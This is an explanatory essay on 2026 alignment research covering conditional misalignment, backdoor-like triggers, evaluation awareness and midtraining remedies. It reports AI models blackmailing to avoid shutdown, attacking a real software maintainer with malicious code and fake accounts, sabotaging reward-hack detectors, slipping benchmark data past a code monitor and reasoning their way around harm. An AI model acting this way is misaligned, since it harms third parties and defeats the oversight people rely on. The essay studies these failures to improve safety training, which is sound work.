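Inoculated models were the least predictable. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset containing 90 answers that match the biography of Adolf Hitler. After ordinary training on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question had the same unusual format as those answers. After inoculation, most of the models rarely or never gave that name without a system prompt, but they gave it nearly every time when the inoculation line was restored. Some lines with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the original. Among models that differed only in their random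 seeds, one such line had no effect on some and brought the persona back 90 per cent of the time in others. With a second inoculation line, only prompts very close to that line brought the persona back.

The cue a model learns may therefore differ from the one its developers intended. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related result for a special token that marked the harmful training examples. The models responded more to the token's presence than to its meaning. Prompts that negated the token often still brought out the misbehaviour, though the amount varied widely between random seeds.

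These experiments were small, and their training differed from Anthropic's in important ways. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, but many of the examples here came from elsewhere. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the inoculation line 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the examples lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues also think reward hacking is less closely associated with evil in the training text than insecure code or a Nazi persona, which would make reward hacking easier to explain away.

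In the production setting, misalignment also came to depend on context. MacDiarmid's team took models that had learned to hack their rewards and gave them the usual safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in agentic ones.

### Hidden or gone

Researchers had already shown that such conditions can be hard to remove when somebody creates them on purpose. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved maliciously only when a particular trigger appeared. The malicious behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. In conditional misalignment nobody chooses the trigger, so it is harder to know what to look for.

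Some newer methods make the cue harder to meet, by accident or on purpose. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) inoculate most of the examples but leave 5 per cent clean, and repeat the clean ones under many different prompts. Across six combinations of model and trait, the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it, but it still appeared under prompts that did.

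Africa and Holmes replace the English line with a newly invented token, which they remove before anyone uses the model, so that no user can type it. After Qwen3.6 was fine-tuned this way on reckless advice about extreme sports, the usual English request produced misaligned answers 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it. An automatic prompt search using the weights of another model, Gemma, recovered the bad advice almost as fully as the English line would have, but the same search failed on Qwen.

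De la Fuente and Conmy saw the opposite problem, in which later training wore away a good behaviour. They took a model that had learned a philosophical outlook meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, and trained it further on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point the model had lost 88 per cent of the improvement, compared with 39 per cent for a version that had first read documents about the outlook. Each result comes from a single training run. We can't tell from rising misbehaviour alone whether the outlook was gone or had become tied to prompts like those that taught it.

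Good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. The model may give them because a bad influence on its behavior is gone, or because the questions lack the cue that would activate it. A good influence that appears in every test may also depend on something the tests share, such as a chat format, the name Claude or signs that a test is under way. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to guess what the cue is and vary it.

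Murray and colleagues built a tool, SURF, that automates part of the guessing. It starts from a written description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and writes hundreds of prompts with randomly combined features, such as being in Russian or mentioning cars. It then favours the features of the prompts that came closest to producing the failure, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. The researchers used it to find prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 wrongly refused, including a routine programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. Almost none of the prompts that SURF found for Claude Opus 4.5 led to a wrongful refusal. The search covers only single replies, and only failures that somebody has thought to describe.

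## Judging an act wrong when asked, and doing it anyway

SURF covers only single replies, and developers have also done most of their safety training on single replies. In fictional agentic tests, a Claude 4 model might blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues traced much of the Claude 4 models' misconduct in these tests to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat.

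In a chat, a person usually reads the model's answer before anything happens, and the question often makes clear what is at stake. In an agentic task, the model's output takes effect at once. The user may write a single message at the start, and the context then fills with file listings, error messages and the model's own notes. A harmful act can be one step among hundreds, and nobody asks the model whether it is harmful.

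A model can therefore behave well in one setting and badly in the other. Chat-style safety training produced this result in the reward-hacking models that Monte MacDiarmid's team studied. In one agentic test, the model helped write software to detect reward hacking and sometimes deliberately made the software ineffective.

However, chat tests and agentic tests usually present different situations, so a model might do worse in agentic tests because it misunderstood the situation, not because it cared less. A better comparison is to ask a model about the act it is about to commit, and then observe whether it goes ahead.

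### One act, judged and carried out

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this comparison after an incident in its own testing. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 strayed from a simulated hacking exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

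A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long task it periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) produced such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for real people, with neutral ones, then added up to 16 corrections that made it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. One correction was that the task never named the people concerned, and another was that the attack would have consequences for real people.

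The researchers used each version of the summary in two ways. They let the model resume its work for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the outside world's responses. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no corrections to 16, for a total of 225 per model.

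Mythos 5 needed about four corrections before it usually called the attack harmful and out of scope. Its answers became more accurate with more corrections, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 corrections in its notes, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. This doesn't prove that it always would, since a model that attacked 89 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of attacking in all 25. Even 89 per cent would be a very high rate for a model that says, when asked, that the attack would harm somebody.

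The researchers then added a section to the model's own notes telling it outright not to attack these people and to undo what it had already done to them. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers point out that such an instruction would normally come from the developer or the user. The notes also contradicted themselves, because they still listed the attack among the next steps, and the model remarked on this in its reasoning. This makes the three attacks less shocking than defiance of a clear order would be. Järviniemi and colleagues still find them concerning, which is reasonable, because a cautious agent with contradictory notes would stop and check.

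The count of attacks includes runs in which the model only prepared to harm the maintainer, as well as runs in which it tried or succeeded. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, ran the simulation and classified the runs, although it was also one of the models being tested.

### How the question changes the gap

The researchers gave the same notes to other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

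The size of the gap depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only three models showed a clear discrepancy. The table also shows results from a second experiment, in which the researchers put models through 100 new simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

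| Model | Attacks despite saying it would harm a real person | Attacks despite saying the maintainer is real | New exercises: tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main reason for holding back in the new exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | yes | yes | 60 | practical obstacles |
| Opus 4.8 | yes | yes | 8 | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | yes | yes | 1 | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | yes | slight at most | 0.3 | out of scope or harmful |
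| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | slight at most | 7 | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | yes | slight at most | 0 | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | no | no | 0 | out of scope or harmful |

The question of whether an attack would harm a real person mentions harm, and it is easy to answer yes. Whether the maintainer is real is a question about evidence, and the answer bears more directly on whether to proceed. Some of the apparent hypocrisy of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 may therefore come from the first question, which might draw a cautious answer from a model that had not decided whether its target was real. For Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the gap between answer and action appears with either question, so the wording can't explain it.

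The second experiment also makes it unlikely that the July incident was a one-off. But it shows a large difference between models, and the last column of the table gives reason for caution about the low rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it abandoned an attack, it usually did so, judging by its reasoning, because the attack would be difficult. Such a model might behave worse as it became more skilled. The 8 per cent figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of context before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

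Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never carried through an attack of their own in the new exercises, but they frequently continued the one in Mythos 5's notes. The exercises were different, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. One possible reason for the difference is that a model treats the notes as a record of its own work, and is more likely to continue a course of action than to choose it.

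### Before the attack and during it

Anthropic's own experiments also suggest this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of the institute's 43 runs with it. Anthropic replayed the main incident from a point just before the attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

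Anthropic then edited the model's notes to warn it, before the attack began, that its actions could harm real people. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 83 to 13 per cent. But once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2 per cent of replays, and in only 5 per cent when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". After several steps, the model concluded from its own progress notes that its approach was sound, and it discounted later signs of harm.

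The institute's replays started later, which may explain why its 16 corrections made no difference when the early warning did. By then Mythos 5 had already opened an account under a false identity and posted a deceptive message to the maintainer's project, so its notes described an attack in progress. If the model stopped 5 per cent of the time at that stage, 25 runs would still include no stops more than a quarter of the time.

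The additive formula, which sums influences on the log-odds scale, allows a rough comparison of Anthropic's two results. The early warning raised the probability that the model holds back from 0.17 to 0.87, a shift of 3.5 in log-odds. The later evidence raised it from 0.02 to 0.05, a shift of 0.95. If a warning were one more influence in the sum and equally strong at both moments, it would have raised the later probability from 0.02 to about 0.40.

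The two messages were not identical, and stopping isn't quite the same decision as not starting. Still, the discrepancy is large enough to suggest that momentum both pushed the model to continue and made the warning less effective once the model was committed.

### Not triggered, outweighed or argued away

The explanation that best fits the history of safety training is that a value can fail to guide a decision when nothing prompts the model to consider it. A direct question about harm resembles the conversations in which models learned caution, and it prompts them to think about harm by mentioning it. A model in the middle of a task gets no such prompt. In the institute's replays, models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of their attacking runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, they may never have considered harm.

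Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the alignment training of Mythos 5 may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not check this because they had no detailed information about the training. The explanation is also incomplete, since the corrected notes included an explicit statement that the attack would affect real people. In a fair number of runs, the model considered the harm and attacked anyway.

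One could test the idea further by leaving the model's answer in its context and letting it continue the task. If the model stopped after writing "this would harm a real person", the value had needed only a prompt to guide its actions. If it continued, something must have outweighed the value.

The model was under strong pressure to finish. Its instructions said not to give up if its first approach failed, and the permitted approaches had failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the instructions for some exercises mistakenly put the network that the intended solution required off limits, and that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. An explicit order not to attack mostly worked, perhaps because it made the attack useless for completing the task. Anthropic found no sign that the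 model was pursuing a goal of its own.

Mythos 5 sometimes came close to reasoning that the attack would hurt somebody but that finishing mattered more, as one would expect if concern for other people had simply lost to this pressure. More often, it concluded that the maintainer was part of the simulation, so there was nobody to hurt.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reasons toward a conclusion that permits it to continue, whatever the evidence supports. They listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid. In the most common, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. In another, the model took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it really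 was 2026.

In a few of its justifications, the model used a moral judgement as a reason to attack. It argued that responsible designers would never make an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. The premise is sound, and roughly what one would hope a model had learned about hacking other people. But the argument assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in doubt. The value was evidently present in the model's reasoning, and it helped to justify the attack it should have prevented.

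Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. All of the invalid justifications supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model that said so could give valid reasons, and invalid ones would mostly come from models that said the maintainer was simulated.

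In a more convincing experiment, the researchers took runs that began with all 16 corrections and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn as it proceeded with the attack. It said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, and gave more invalid reasons. Opus 5 judged that what Mythos 5 had newly observed counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, was neutral in 6, and favoured a link in only 1. As Mythos 5 became more committed to the attack, its stated view moved against the evidence.

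In September 2026, Anthropic reported a similar pattern in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library during another exercise. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from that run without the surrounding task, the copies were much more likely to recognise the results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been at the time. So the model could interpret the evidence, but did so less accurately when the interpretation threatened its plan.

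In the same incident, when Mythos 5 found evidence that its surroundings were real, it sometimes remarked that its next step would succeed either way. This may explain why so many corrections had so little effect, since correcting a belief doesn't change a plan that doesn't depend on it. In Anthropic's replays of the incident, only unambiguous evidence made Mythos 5 stand down. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a company it knew to be real, because it assumed the company was a permitted target. Hints that the attack was unauthorised cut its attack rate substantially, as one would expect if the assumption was sincere.

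The three explanations probably describe parts of one process. Pressure to complete the task inclines the model towards conclusions that let it continue. The model writes those conclusions in its notes, which become part of the context for its next decision. In that context the maintainer is a fictional character, so the model's concern for real people isn't triggered. On this view, the value is outweighed at first and inactive later, and it becomes harder to reactivate as the model writes more. This would explain why the early warning worked and the later one didn't.

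The cause of the bias is unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for reaching whatever conclusions help them complete tasks. Anthropic looked for a cause in its own training data and found instances of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on. The company could not identify a single root cause.

The bias also makes oversight harder in practice. Anthropic tried new monitors that check a model's reasoning after the fact for recklessness or sabotage. They would have missed the incident with the software library, because the model's reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

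### Doubts about the answers and the simulations

The model's answers are no more reliable as evidence of its values than its conduct is. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply. Its judgement of an act thus depended on context, just as its conduct did, so the answer is not clearly the model's real value, nor the attack clearly a lapse from it.

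All the replays were simulations, so a model that says its targets are simulated is correct. If it worked this out from flaws in the simulation, its attacks would be weak evidence of what it would do to real people. This is unlikely to explain the behaviour of Mythos 5, which considered whether its results were simulated in only 9 per cent of the institute's replays. The problem is serious for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of the new exercises, but in 89 per cent of them stated that the results were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of their main comparison.

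The models that behaved well can be misjudged in the opposite way. In the new exercises, Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its alignment in only 2 per cent of samples, while more recent Anthropic models did so far more often. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. Opus 5.5 may have refrained from attacking because it cared about the maintainer, or because it noticed that someone was watching. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the models were merely cautious under observation.

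The institute's evidence comes only from hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that it applies more widely, but there are some signs that it does. Claude Fable 5, the version of the model family that Anthropic offers to the public, took part in price-fixing in a simulated business and rationalised it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that the failures behind the July incident were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents".

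The model that bought the non-refundable ticket might behave in the same way. If a user asked it in a chat whether to buy a ticket that clashes with a hospital appointment, it would say no. But after two hours of comparing fares, with a note in its context that the cheapest flight is the right one, it might read the email about the appointment and decide that it was probably a routine check-up the user could move. Nobody has run that experiment, and the pressure in a booking task is much weaker than in a contest that the model can't win fairly.

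### Agents in teams

In all of these experiments one model worked alone, but companies increasingly have several agents share a task. If each agent left it to the others to look for harm, the team could also do something that its members would judge wrong if asked.

Psychologists have observed this in people and call it diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent reported the emergency before the sound cut off, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. The students in the larger groups still cared, and many were visibly upset, but each could suppose that somebody else had already gone for help.

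Suppose one agent reads the user's email and another books the flight. The first sees the hospital appointment but doesn't buy tickets, and the second buys the ticket without seeing the email. Each might give the right answer if someone described the whole situation and asked what to do. Testing each agent separately would reveal no problem, because the failure comes from how they divide the work.

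Giving one agent the job of looking for harm might help if the agents could already recognize harm and only lacked an occasion to look for it. Mythos 5 had plenty of occasions, and it described the harm in its notes. An agent that had spent hours on the task and had already explained the harm away in its notes might be of little use in that job.

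## Training values to hold in more situations

An agent that talks itself into causing harm may have had too little practice resisting temptation, so Kutasov and colleagues first tried giving a model more practice. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional agentic scenarios in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. On average it did so 22 per cent of the time. They then had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted, and trained it on those. The rate fell only to 15 per cent.

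### Doing right and saying why

Those transcripts all showed the right conduct in a situation much like the test, but in many of them the AI simply ignored the temptation. The researchers therefore generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within society's rules. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model had to learn to reason this way without it. In one new transcript, an AI could falsify performance data after an unfair comparison with another system. It reasoned that this would be deception and that it should instead object through the proper channels. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as many tokens of them cut it to about 1 per cent.

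In an even better set of examples, the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid, where staff must approve any defensive measure that affects more than a tenth of the network. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve responses, and the user wants to know how far to raise the limit. The model declines to pick a number. It asks what caused the blackout that led to the rule, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the security software more authority.

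| Added training | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct in the three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15 |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasoning | 29 | about 3 |
| The same, larger set | 85 | about 1 |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The advice set matched a set 28 times larger. Its effect depended on a rewriting step, not on its form. Claude drafted a question and an answer for each example, then reread the answer beside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no added training.

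Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Blackmail is one of the behaviours it examines.

### Training on the test

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from its training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models.

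A test is useful because its results help predict behavior in situations nobody has tried. When Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed people in a story, this was evidence of a wider fault, since nobody had trained it on such stories. Once developers train on similar stories, a low blackmail rate may mean that they removed the fault, or only that the model learned how to act in this kind of story. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

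The scoring formula for cues shows how large the error could be. Suppose misconduct starts at 22 per cent everywhere and training lowers it to 1 per cent in the test, a fall of 3.3 in log-odds. If half of that fall depends on features of the test scenarios, misconduct elsewhere is still 5 per cent. If four fifths does, it is 13 per cent, though the test score is 1 per cent in both cases. In the plane ticket example, developers might train a model on hundreds of trips that clash with hospital appointments. The model would then check for appointments before buying a ticket, but might still book a non-refundable hotel for the week of a funeral.

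The advice examples resemble the test much less, so a good score after training on them is better evidence. The model trained on them also had the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader audit, ahead of models trained on the smaller and larger sets of imitation scenarios.

Anthropic's automated search for remedies takes more elaborate precautions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks counted, but never saw the questions. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that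 a method achieved:

closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. Using the geometric mean therefore rewards a change that shows up in several differently built tests.

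The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved the result on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. The methods also seem to have weakened instruction-following. Scores on a test of it fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, though each fall was within the margin of error.

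Some agents tried to train on the test anyway. In 10 of the 1,601 methods, an agent copied a benchmark's format into its training data and tried to get this past the monitor that checked its code. None of these methods reached the top three.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method used about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score to 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so few examples, but the comparison is biased in the search's favour because the same audit was used to choose the best method. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

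### Documents that supply the missing value

The same examples of behavior can fit more than one value. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to settle in advance which value a model would learn from such examples. They first trained it on many synthetic articles, reports and other documents about its specification, the document in which its developers set out how it should act and why. This is a form of midtraining, which comes after pretraining and before the developers teach the model how to behave.

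In their clearest demonstration, the researchers wrote two specifications containing the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One specification explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one specification, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held across four random seeds.

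Unlike the two developers in the coin example, Li and colleagues put the goal itself into the training data. If Brown and Young's formula holds for language models, most of the value learned from the cheese conversations would go to affordability when the documents have made the network pick up affordability more strongly than Americanness. That would explain why the documents and conversations had a larger effect together than the documents had alone.

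The researchers then applied the method to a company email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can prevent this by, for example, leaking company data. The specification for this experiment directly addressed self-preservation, explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model only on such exchanges, which included written reasoning about the specification.

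| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misconduct (%) | Qwen3-32B: misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 68 | 54 |
| Chat examples with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then chat examples | 5 | 7 |

The gap was widest when there were few examples. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct without documents, so the test could no longer show a difference between the two methods. Documents may therefore reduce the number of examples needed, at least on this test.

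Kutasov and colleagues cut Claude's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on a large set of documents that discussed its constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. They explained why a character acted as it did, and showed it setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3.

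The researchers also turned the documents into question-and-answer conversations with the same content. Models trained on these knew the constitution less well than models trained on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts from documents during pretraining, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

### OpenAI's negative result

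OpenAI had tried something similar two months earlier, with little success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) describes three training runs of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One run included 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs choose the right action. Another included the same number of documents in which AIs choose the wrong action, and the third had no added documents. All three models then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

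One model had read documents about good AIs, another had read documents about bad AIs, and a third had read neither. On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. On chat tests, the first two models mostly scored alike, and neither scored below the third. On agentic tests, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

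Good and bad examples thus had similar effects on conduct in chat. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document made alignment more salient to the model, which might have helped it learn good habits later. They also mention that documents about AI misbehaviour could make a model better at recognising tests, in which case higher scores would not mean better values. This second possibility also applies to Anthropic's documents.

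One of the exceptions in OpenAI's chat tests was blackmail, where the model trained on text about good AIs did better than the model trained on text about bad ones. Blackmail is also the test where Anthropic reports its largest gains from training on documents. The two companies' results therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest, though Anthropic also found improvements on its broader audit.

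OpenAI's documents were about fictional AIs, many of Anthropic's described Claude, and Li and colleagues' described the model's own specification. It may matter whether a document is about the character the model will later play. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. Documents claiming that AI assistants naturally develop compassion for animals made a small model noticeably more compassionate toward them than did documents about animal welfare that did not mention AI.

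Later training also differed. Li and colleagues found that documents alone worked far less well than documents combined with chat examples, and OpenAI's model never received examples of good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents lasted through reinforcement learning and added to its effects. But their reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, and a value survives more easily when later training also rewards it. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was aimed at solving problems.

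In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, a value spread to a new situation but its effect on test scores faded with further training. A model trained on about 2,500 pro-animal documents scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the format may not explain the higher score. The document-trained model also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned. The researchers then gave both models ordinary instruction training on unrelated subjects. After 2,500 samples, the document-trained model scored 48 per cent and the other scored 42. After 5,000, their scores were almost equal, at 52.2 and 51.7 per cent.

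They suspect the order of training explains part of this, because they gave the documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant. Yet Li and colleagues did the same in their agentic experiment, as one of them explained in the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*. One participant in that discussion thought the documents should come before a model has any idea of what it is, because otherwise it might take them as a description of what its trainers want to see and play along.

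The results may also depend on which company trains the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the approach on Gemini 3 Flash and tested it on four tasks unlike the training examples, including conversations with a simulated patient who tries to get the model to confirm delusions. Training on chat examples of good conduct helped on all four. Training on documents helped on most, often adding to the improvement from the chat examples, but only after many weeks in which the documents didn't help or damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the values they were meant to have but did not reliably act on them.

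Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* offers a possible reason why chat examples worked so well with Gemini. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour seems to come from pretraining and fine-tuning together, with little from reinforcement learning. The researchers do not claim that this holds for other companies' models, and a model whose character was shaped more by reinforcement learning might respond differently to the same examples.

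### Two per cent

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test so far of training on documents. Its models act as dispatchers choosing one of five ships for a trading voyage. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice of ship.

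When the two motives conflicted, the largest model behaved as its documents would suggest. It chose the charter's ship 90 per cent of the time after reading about the charter, and the profitable ship 92 per cent of the time after reading about profit. This repeats the cheese result on a larger scale. But the researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with examples that favoured profit. After that change, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, even though it had read 190 million tokens of documents.

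In the coin game, too, it made a large difference when 2 per cent of the examples separated the two goals. The documents tell the model which value to follow where its training examples leave that open, and they have less influence when other examples point to a different value. A developer should expect the documents to lose influence in the same way if the training data includes a few careless rewards for finishing the task at any cost.

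The 164 examples also changed how the model weighed the charter against price. Before them, the charter model kept to the charter even as the charter's ship became more expensive. Afterwards, it kept to the charter less as the price rose, which is how a value behaves when other considerations can outweigh it. The model still discussed and endorsed the charter in chat about as often as before. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable ship.

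Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that appeared only in the documents and not in the training examples, as was the case for two of the seven rules. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers obeying the two rules with general descriptions of the rules. This is discouraging because midtraining is meant to teach conduct that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

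A model's own experience can override what it learned from documents in the same way. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny trained a model with 70 billion weights on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped that if the model later learned to hack, it would not draw wider conclusions about itself. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model had learned to hack.

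### Are the reasons doing the work?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than demonstrating the conduct alone. Their strongest evidence is the fall from 15 to 3 per cent, where both sets of examples showed the same choice and differed mainly in the reasoning. Li and colleagues compared two ways of expanding a written specification of five rules: explaining the value behind each rule, or adding detailed subrules of about the same length. Both reduced misconduct and what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act, much as Mythos 5 did with the scope of its exercise. In Qwen2.5, explanations cut policy misuse from 20 to 2 per cent, and subrules cut it to 12 per cent. In Qwen3, explanations cut it from 6 per cent to none, and subrules cut it to 2 per cent.

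The success of the subrules casts some doubt on the view that understanding is what matters, since a longer list of rules also makes the intended conduct clearer. A more direct test found that giving reasons made almost no difference. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained one open model, gpt-oss-20b, on three constitutions containing the same five rules. One gave no reasons, another stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from a value. The three models behaved about equally well after training. When they were then rewarded for breaking the rule against harm, they broke it about equally often and were equally likely to argue that it did not cover the case.

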